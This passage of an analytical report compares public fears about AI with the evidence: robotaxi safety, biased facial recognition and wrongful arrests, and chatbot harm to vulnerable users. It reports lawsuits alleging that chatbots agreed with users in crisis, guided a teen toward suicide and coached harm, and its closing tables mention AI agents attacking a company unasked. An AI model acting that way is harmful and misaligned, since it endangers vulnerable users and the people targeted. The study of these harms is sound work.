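Later polls are mixed and suggest that the record is changing minds slowly, if at all. In February 2026, 71 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In June, JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that awareness was growing but confidence wasn't. In October, after the IIHS study had made national news, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*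 (Broderick, 2026) reported that Americans might be warming to the cars.

One reason may be that few people have seen the driving behind this record. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the miles Waymo's cars had driven on their own by June 2026 equal roughly 45 minutes of American driving. Mengesha and colleagues also estimate that incidents involving injury or property damage, across all companies, fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, but the total nearly doubled because the cars drove about 3.3 times as far. Someone who follows the news would see more incidents and could easily conclude that the cars were getting worse.

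Some failures don't appear in crash rates. AAA's researchers mention robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses and through active police scenes, and suggest that coverage of these incidents has shaped opinion. People who distrust the cars for this reason aren't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

Living near self-driving cars doesn't seem to reassure people much. Bishop found that few adults in any region would feel comfortable riding in one. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo has operated since 2023, were still skeptical of the cars' safety when surveyed in spring 2026, and that only 5 percent had recently used an autonomous ride service. Comparing answers to the same question in Phoenix and in a similar city without robotaxis would properly test whether living near the cars makes a difference.

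*America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 adults in which 72 percent of those who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. Much of this gap must be self-selection, since people who are afraid of the cars don't book rides. Only 7 percent of adults had taken a ride, so even if riding caused the whole gap, doubling that share would raise comfort nationwide by less than four percentage points.

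### When a Tesla crash counts against Waymo

Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported that 22 percent of Americans in AAA's 2023 survey expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. Anyone who believes this would see a Tesla crash on Autopilot as a failure of a self-driving car, and so as evidence against Waymo.

News coverage encourages people to confuse driver assistance with driverless cars. InsideEVs reported AAA's 2025 figures in an article about fear of robotaxis, then turned to the troubles of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which both required a driver's attention. Old crashes also return to the news. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot reached for his dropped phone and killed a woman standing beside the road. Like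 the 2018 crash in Tempe, it involved an automated car, a distracted person behind the wheel and a dead pedestrian. Driver assistance can keep producing such cases however well driverless cars perform, so the public's picture from 2018 continues to look current. Waymo's driverless cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 predicted by the benchmark.

Tesla made the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving even less clear in June 2025, when it launched a robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in each car. Drivers may also stop watching the road if they hear that self-driving cars crash 68 percent less often than people and think a Tesla on Autopilot is self-driving.

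## Biased facial recognition

Fear of self-driving cars stayed high while Waymo's safety record improved. By contrast, the public may have lost interest in facial recognition while police, shops and border officers used it more.

From about 2016 to 2020, critics feared that facial recognition software made more mistakes on women and people with darker skin, who would then be wrongly stopped, searched or arrested. They usually blamed the photographs used to train it. One influential collection of faces was 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white. The software was already in use. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cited a 2016 investigation that found at least 117 million Americans were in police facial recognition networks.

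### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* became the best-known evidence for this fear. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru split into "lighter" and "darker" halves. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial products that classify faces as male or female.

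| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An error rate above 30 percent is very poor for software that companies were already selling, given that a coin toss would be wrong half the time. The portraits were also easy, with people facing the camera in decent light.

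The African portraits tended to be lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the portraits from South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied most. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women.

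These products guessed people's sex, though, and didn't identify anybody. Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is a different task, and Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work. Many people who cited them missed this. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that critics had widely used such results against facial recognition, which the studies hadn't tested.

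### False matches and false non-matches

Grother and his colleagues work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the identification software itself. This software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the two photographs as showing the same person.

Facial recognition software can make a false match, which links photographs of two different people, or a false non-match, which fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the similarity threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. A false non-match is a nuisance to someone unlocking a phone, while a false match in a criminal investigation can make an innocent person a suspect.

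In 2019 Grother and colleagues reported tests of 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On good-quality photographs, false matches were most common among people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Women had more false matches than men, but this gap was smaller than the racial gap.

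People who feared biased facial recognition were right about who was more likely to be misidentified, even though their most famous evidence came from another task. Buolamwini called NIST's results "a comprehensive rebuttal" of companies that denied the problem, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. But the gaps weren't universal, and NIST noted that the most equitable algorithms for searching a database were also among the most accurate.

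The software has since improved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the error rate for searching mugshots fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. In March 2026, the best algorithm for comparing two mugshots missed one true match in 500 when its threshold was set to allow one false match in a million.

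Facial recognition still falsely matches some groups far more often than others. In NIST's March 2025 results, the ten best algorithms had on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The top algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, versus once in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This last contrast is the least reliable, because such narrow groups have fewer photographs, so a few labeled with the wrong name could distort the result. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap is only about 1.5-fold in practice. He has an interest in a low figure, but NIST's photographs do differ from those his customers use.

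They also differ from a blurry still from a shop's security camera. Grother (2026) shows in *Face Recognition* that very low resolution can itself cause false matches, so the error rate in police searches may be far higher than in the benchmarks.

He also gives a formula for the number of false matches in a group:

false matches ≈ searches × people in the database × false match rate

In his example, group A has 20,000 people in a database and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Group B has 80,000 people and a rate of 1 in 10 million. For simplicity, people are only ever confused with members of their own group. A thousand searches for each group would produce:

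A: 1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200 false matches

B: 1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8 false matches

If police arrested more people from group A and added their mugshots to the database, false matches for that group would rise even if the software stayed the same. The racial gap therefore depends partly on whom police search for and whose photographs they keep.

### Did attention fade?

Newspaper attention to the ethics of AI rose quickly in 2018, the year *Gender Shades* appeared. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) sampled 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and mid-September 2018. The share that discussed ethics rose from 8.1 percent in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018, or from about 10 articles to about 38.

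The study by Chuan and colleagues can't show how much of the jump was due to facial recognition. "Ethics" covers much more than bias, and one article in the sample was about using AI against the illegal wildlife trade. The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data also broke that year. The study counted bias separately as a risk, and it came behind technical shortcomings, job loss and privacy.

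In the summer of 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that Amazon's facial recognition software had falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, and that people of color were overrepresented among them. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent instead of the 99 percent it recommended for police.

Public concern about biased facial recognition probably peaked in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Within a few days, IBM said it would leave the general facial recognition business, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a federal law existed. Police still had plenty of other suppliers, including Clearview AI, whose database contains billions of photographs from the internet. Two weeks after the announcements, the New York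 Times reported the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, the first publicly known wrongful arrest caused by a false match.

The evidence that attention then faded is weaker. Virginia and New Orleans loosened their restrictions on police use of facial recognition in 2022, which suggests less political pressure. In a Pew Research Center survey from November 2021, 46 percent of Americans thought widespread police use would be good for society and 27 percent thought it would be bad. But about two thirds expected police to use it to monitor Black and Hispanic neighborhoods more than others. In 2024, Pew found that 55 percent were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions generally.

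These questions were worded differently and prompted respondents about the problem, so the answers show that many people still recognized it, but not whether it was on their minds. Chuan and colleagues' data end too early to help. Repeating their count through 2026, and counting facial recognition separately from other ethical topics, would be a much better test. Until someone does that, "faded" is a reasonable guess for the years after 2020, though the lawsuits of 2026 have brought back at least some attention.

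### From a match to an arrest

The Federation of American Scientists knew of at least nine wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at more than a dozen. The table describes seven of them. Two come from lawsuits covered in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) and TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

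| Person | How the match led to an arrest | What should have raised doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Michigan | An employee of the shop's insurer, who had only seen the video, picked his photo | The video was poor, and police didn't check his alibi |
| Christopher Gatlin, Missouri | Police steered the injured victim toward his photo | The suspect's face was grainy and partly hidden by a hood |
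| Porcha Woodruff, Michigan | The victim of a carjacking picked her photo | She was eight months pregnant, and the woman on video was not |
| Dillon, Florida | Police used the match to challenge his alibi | He said he had been more than 300 miles away |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | A detective allegedly relied on the match alone | He was not at the bank when someone presented the check |
| Trevis Williams, New York | The victim picked him from a photo lineup | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described |
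| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | A match linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota | She had never been to North Dakota |

Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. Lipps, who is white, spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

In every case the software made a false match, but police could have discovered the mistake with ordinary detective work. Many police searches don't use a similarity threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however poor the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong. Grother and colleagues concluded in 2019 that differences in false match rates are "immaterial" in such searches, because what matters is how the human reviewer responds. That goes a little too far, since a reviewer may trust a wrong match more if it has a high score.

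Human review is a weak safeguard. People find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, especially those of another race, and they miss many of the software's mistakes. A witness doesn't necessarily help either. The software chose the candidate because he looks like the perpetrator, and a witness may pick him from a lineup for the same reason, so police can mistake the software's match and the witness's identification for independent evidence.

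Some searches had no realistic chance of working. When one security image was too poor to produce a result, a detective who thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a picture of Harrelson instead.

This reliance on a match probably explains a growing share of the harm as the software improves, but it was already a factor in Robert Williams's case, so the public threat model of 2020 was incomplete from the start. It was also slightly wrong about who the victims were. Women have more false matches per comparison, but five of the seven people in the table are men, perhaps because police search for men more often.

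Accuracy still matters. In December 2025 the British government published tests of software that police used to search mugshots. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people and 5.5 percent of searches for Black people.

### Rules about evidence

Newer rules address reliance on a match more directly. Detroit police now need other evidence before they put someone identified by the software in a lineup. Montana and Utah require a warrant for a facial recognition search, and Maryland limits searches to serious crimes and requires police to tell the defense about them. San Francisco and Boston went further and banned police use of the software.

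In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". This was an early ruling, and the detective denies wrongdoing. According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy of treating a match as only a lead. New York had a similar policy when its police arrested Trevis Williams. Such a policy evidently isn't enough by itself, although detectives have a stronger reason to follow it if they can be sued personally.

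### More searches and more surveillance

About 10 percent of American police departments use facial recognition. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years. If 1 percent of those were mistakes, that would be 29 wrongful arrests in one city, more than twice the dozen or so known nationwide. Nobody knows the real share, partly because defendants don't always learn that police used the software.

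Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses facial recognition to identify people and check their immigration status, so a false match could lead the agency to detain a citizen. At the border, Americans can opt out, but visitors can't, and the government keeps visitors' photographs for 75 years.

As with robotaxi incidents, the total number of mistakes can rise even while mistakes per search fall. Deployment can also create bias, as it did at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in neighborhoods that were disproportionately non-white. Its staff wrongly confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators later imposed a five-year ban on the company's use of the technology in its shops.

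Greater accuracy does not reassure people who object to surveillance, because a camera that recognizes everyone at a protest is more threatening if it never makes a mistake. The European Union's AI Act partly reflects this concern. Since February 2025, it has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

### Did the attention fix the software?

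Defenders of the early warnings can reply that error rates fell because of those warnings. If so, some loss of interest would be a sign that the warnings worked.

After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft quickly improved its results for darker-skinned women by balancing its training data. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the study's three companies in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named, and found error rates of 31 and 22.5 percent respectively for the same group. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested those two companies earlier, but it suggests that public embarrassment led the named companies to improve.

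The case that attention drove improvement is weaker for identification, because NIST found that errors had been halving about every two years for decades, so much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Attention better explains why racial gaps narrowed. The company scientist who gave the 1.5 figure said that NIST's tests had helped his firm find and reduce the gaps. But the Federation of American Scientists found that only some leading companies had narrowed their relative gaps within two or three years, and that the gaps had widened at a few others.

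Even where the reply is right, it applies only to the software. Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, more than seven years after *Gender Shades*. More balanced training photographs would not have led anyone to check whether she had ever been to North Dakota.

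## Chatbots and vulnerable users

People fear that a chatbot will make things worse for someone who is already lonely, suicidal or losing touch with reality, by agreeing with them or by taking the place of other people. Most people seem to have learned of this danger from the families of users who had died. By contrast, researchers had published evidence of bias in face-analysis software two years before the public heard of a wrongful arrest.

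### Early warnings

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that even brief use could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". By this he meant the belief that the program understood them, not psychosis. He had still identified how people could come to trust a machine with their feelings.

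Companion apps later turned this into a business, offering chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered one of them, Replika, to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on another app, Chai.

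The harm was therefore in the news by 2023, but pollsters rarely offered it as an answer. Monmouth University's 2015 and 2023 questions about AI's dangers concerned jobs and human extinction. In August 2023 Pew asked whether AI helped or hurt in eight areas, including car safety and policing, but companionship was not one of them. Pew had come closer in December 2022, when 79 percent of Americans said they would not want to use a chatbot for mental health support, though they could have thought it would be useless rather than dangerous. Some people who explained their concern about AI to Pew in their own words in 2021 had mentioned a loss of human connection.

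### What the lawsuits allege

| Date | Who sued | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The mother of Sewell Setzer III, 14, against Character.AI | Its chatbots abused him sexually and emotionally, which led to his suicide |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, 16, against OpenAI | ChatGPT guided him toward suicide |
| June 2026 | Florida, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | They marketed ChatGPT as safe despite knowing its dangers |
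| October 2026 | Eight more states, against OpenAI | ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults |

The later suits cover much more than suicide. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt others. The states also blame OpenAI for the agent break-ins.

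A state's allegations do not establish any of this. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on personal knowledge only for the defendants' public statements, and on "information and belief" for everything else. Florida is suing over deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, so a court could rule against OpenAI's marketing without deciding whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Character.AI settled the families' cases early in 2026 for an undisclosed amount (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*), and a settlement leaves the question of cause open.

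The alleged mechanism has better support. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and that August it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally propose that delusions can grow when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively and it keeps agreeing with them or inventing facts.

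OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. The first point is weak evidence for this denial, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still give harmful answers in the same conversation. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because initial filings often omit relevant facts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company responded to the states that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted industry-wide policies.

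Lawsuits also influenced which cases became news. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 45 articles for which it recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Only four of the 71 noted any alternative explanation, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records. Suicide was by far the most common outcome.

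All 71 articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, although the search went back to November 2022. These dates are consistent with a surge in coverage after the Raine suit, but they don't prove that earlier coverage was rare. The reviewers screened only the first 100 Google News results for each search, which probably favored recent articles, and their sample includes no articles from October 2024, when Setzer's mother sued.

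### From percentages to people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures on scale. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15 percent figure covered possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the first two rates to 800 million weekly users:

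possible psychosis or mania: 0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people

possible suicidal planning or intent: 0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the rates stayed the same, the two groups would number at least 630,000 and 1.35 million people. These figures can't be added to get a total, because some people show signs of both.

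OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, and when a condition is rare, even a low error rate can produce many of them relative to the number of real cases. If 800,000 of the 800 million users were planning suicide, a system that caught 90 percent of them would find 720,000. If it also wrongly flagged 6 in every 10,000 of the other users, that would add about 480,000. The total would be 1.2 million, the same as above, but 40 percent of those would be false positives. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, since some people hide their intentions.

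### Why the rate doesn't show harm

These percentages describe the users' condition, not what ChatGPT did to them. People also planned suicide before chatbots existed. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them showed signs of it for six weeks, the share in any one week would be:

1.4% × 6 ÷ 52 = 0.16%

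That is almost exactly OpenAI's figure. The match is partly luck, because six weeks is a guess, most ChatGPT users live outside the US and many people would never tell a chatbot. But it shows that OpenAI could have found the same rate even if ChatGPT had harmed nobody. The rate is equally compatible with serious harm, because it doesn't show how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT.

Surveys that compare users with non-users have a similar problem. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a study of 20,847 people, daily users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Their AI use may have caused the depression or resulted from it. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describes a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, so at least some of the association probably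 comes from depressed people turning to AI.

The review also cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This finding is closer to what the lawsuits allege because it concerns the chatbot's behavior. But it still depends on how the teenagers interpreted the replies, and it can't show whether any of them acted on what they read.

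### Trials and long-term studies

Random assignment is the best way to separate the effect of a chatbot from the reasons people use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Loneliness fell in the two-week group by 0.10 of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group, which would move someone in the middle of the range past about 4 percent of other people. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and broader well-being did not measurably change.

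Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result suggests that even ordinary use can displace some human contact. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. The benefit was larger for people who had held an account longer, but not for those who used ChatGPT more each day, which is hard to explain by heavy use alone. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, which may have influenced how they described their loneliness.

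Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of them every weekday for four weeks. At first people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder at the end of conversations, especially with the friendlier versions. They were becoming more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

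*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people in which heavier daily users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The trial randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is only a correlation. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people talked to Replika or played word games for three weeks, and the word games were more habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes that study as finding no overall difference in loneliness or human relationships among its 183 participants.

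Longer studies are less reassuring, but their methods are also weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed deeply engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people and reported lower well-being. But almost two thirds of the original group had dropped out, and the second survey measured social contact and well-being at the same time, so low well-being may have led people to withdraw from others rather than the reverse.

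There is also evidence that chatbots help some users. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found short-term reductions in depression and anxiety from mental health chatbots, though the trials did not systematically record harm. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most young adults with AI partners thought the relationship had been good for them, and some used it for support between therapy sessions. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These accounts have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot.

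None of the trials was large or long enough to reveal much about deaths. If chatbots caused one extra suicide a year for every 100,000 users, there would be 8,000 extra deaths a year among 800 million users, but a four-week trial with 2,000 participants would almost certainly record none. The families could therefore be right even though the trials found small average effects on loneliness, but their claims don't show that the average user is in danger.

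### How quickly coverage and polls followed

The delay depends on which events we compare. In the survey in the last two rows, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found that roughly three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Replika downloads reach half a million in a month, April 2020 | New York Times feature on its users, June 2020 | 2 months |
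| Character.AI opens to the public, September 2022 | New York Times article about it, January 2023 | 4 months |
| Character.AI opens to the public, September 2022 | First lawsuit over a user's death, October 2024 | 25 months |
| Belgian report of a suicide, March 2023 | National survey of teenagers about companions, April–May 2025 | 25 months |
| First lawsuit over a user's death, October 2024 | The same survey | 6 months |

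Journalists noticed the apps within months of their becoming popular. Pollsters took about two years after the Belgian case to ask a national sample of teenagers about AI companions, so the harm is missing from earlier polls partly because pollsters hadn't asked about it. Parents may already have been worried about it.

Fieldwork for Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) began about a month after the Raine suit, though Pew had probably planned the survey earlier. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* describes the results as Pew's first on how often teenagers use AI. Sixteen percent of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support, far below the share who had tried a "companion" in the earlier survey. The questions differed, so this gap can't show a decline. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their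 daily lives* adds that 64 percent of teenagers used chatbots, while only 51 percent of parents thought their own child did.

By 2026 pollsters were asking about harm to vulnerable users. In August, a year after the Raine suit, Yam (2026) reported in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more Americans thought chatbots hurt these users than thought they helped. Powell (2026), in *Mental health chatbots for kids?*, describes a survey in which 76 percent of parents were less than comfortable with children using mental health chatbots. Both questions are new, so the results can't show that the lawsuits made people more worried. Pew's 79 percent from 2022 suggests that much of the distrust predated the lawsuits.

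### Is the new picture already out of date?

The best-known victim, Setzer, was a teenager in love with a character on a companion app, but such users were never typical of people who seek company or support from AI. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of British adults had done so in the past year. Of those, 68 percent had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and only 5 percent had used an app designed for companionship. Even in the news articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed, every report about Character.AI concerned a minor, while two thirds of those about ChatGPT concerned adults.

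Character.AI, the companion app in the first suit, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms that the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Harrison Dupré attributes the failure to running costs as well as legal fees, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the app did. During the bankruptcy, the company put users' private conversations up for sale, a danger that few people had in mind in 2024. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected. In December the company announced a winning bidder and said that the sale would exclude minors' accounts and data.

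ChatGPT has changed too. A week after the Raine suit, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to send conversations showing acute distress to more careful models. On test conversations about suicide that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, clinicians later found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. Because the conversations were chosen this way, the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users get a bad answer. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and the Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the eight states' suits may predate it. But Common Sense Media said in October that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended.

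Age limits also miss many children. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion. The share of American adults who use chatbots also rose from 33 percent to 49 percent in two years, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). With more people using chatbots, total harm could grow even if each conversation became safer.

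The main fear, that a chatbot will go along with a person in crisis, still fits the evidence in late 2026. The assumption that the danger comes from companion apps is the most out of date. Parents who keep a child off those apps but allow ChatGPT may be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

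## How closely attention followed risk in the eight cases

The usual picture of chatbot harm, a teenager in love with a character on a companion app, was partly out of date within about a year. Other public pictures of AI's dangers lasted much longer. The table compares all eight cases and gives a range where the dates are uncertain. "Led" means the fear became popular before the risk indicator changed, and "followed" means it did so afterward.

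| Case | Picture became popular | Attention peaked | Risk indicator changed | Lead or lag | Parts out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue superintelligence | 2014–15 | Probably spring 2023 | July 2026: AI agents attack a real company unasked | Led by 11–12 years | Cause, timing |
| AI agent break-ins | July 2026 | September 2026 or later | June–July 2026: the break-ins themselves | Followed by days to 3 months | Cause, mechanism |
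| Job loss | 2013–14 | 2026, in most polls | Late 2022: fewer young workers in exposed occupations | Led by 8–9 years | Cause, mechanism, victim |
| Election deepfakes | 2018 | Probably 2024 | 2024–26: from one robocall to widespread campaign ads | Led by 6–8 years | Cause, mechanism, scale, timing |
| Deepfakes in riots, abuse and fraud | 2018 for riots, early 2024 for abuse and fraud | 2024–26 | Late 2017 for abuse, 2019 for fraud | Followed by 4–6 years (abuse and fraud) | Mechanism, victim |
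| Self-driving cars | 2016–18 | 2017–18 | 2023–25: good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people | Fear still high 1–3 years later | Cause, scale |
| Biased facial recognition | 2016–18 | Probably June 2020 | 2020: first publicly known wrongful arrest | Led by 2–4 years | Mechanism, partly victim |
| Chatbots and vulnerable users | October 2024–August 2025 | Late 2025 or later | March 2023: a Belgian newspaper reports a suicide | Followed by 19–29 months | Cause, victim |

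Only the self-driving row has a strong risk indicator, Waymo's crash record. Employment records are accurate, but economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall in young workers' jobs. Researchers can add up spending on AI campaign ads but not the votes those ads changed. The remaining five rows depend on the first cases that became known. For example, if police wrongly arrested someone in 2017 because of a false match and nobody found out, the public's lead on facial recognition would shrink to a year or disappear.

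The peaks are also uncertain because coverage of AI as a whole rose and fell. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. There were few before 2016. The number peaked in 2019, declined, and surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. The extinction warnings of spring 2023 may have been prominent partly because of that surge. Concern about facial recognition peaked while AI coverage was declining, so a boom in AI news can't explain that peak.

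### How quickly the pictures went out of date

A simple measure of speed is the time between a picture's popular form and the first strong evidence against one of its parts.

| Case | First strong evidence against a part | Part | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent break-ins | August 2026: METR finds that hundreds of agents took part | Cause | 5 weeks |
| Chatbots and vulnerable users | 2025: far more people turn to general assistants than to companion apps | Cause | About 1 year |
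| Deepfakes in riots, abuse and fraud | 2019: a count finds that 96 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic | Victim | About 1 year |
| Biased facial recognition | 2019–20: NIST's tests and the first known case point to how people use a match | Mechanism | 1–4 years |
| Election deepfakes | 2020: a second national election passes without a consequential deepfake | Timing | 2–3 years |
| Job loss | 2019: the 2013 scores fail to predict which occupations shrink | Victim | 5–6 years |
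| Self-driving cars | 2023–25: Waymo's crash rates | Scale | 5–9 years |
| Rogue superintelligence | 2023–26: competing companies' models, then groups of agents | Cause | 8–12 years |

The threat models in these eight cases therefore took between five weeks and about 12 years to go out of date. An average would mean very little because the cases weren't chosen at random. Lists of interesting cases tend to leave out fears that stayed accurate for a decade, since those make less interesting case studies.

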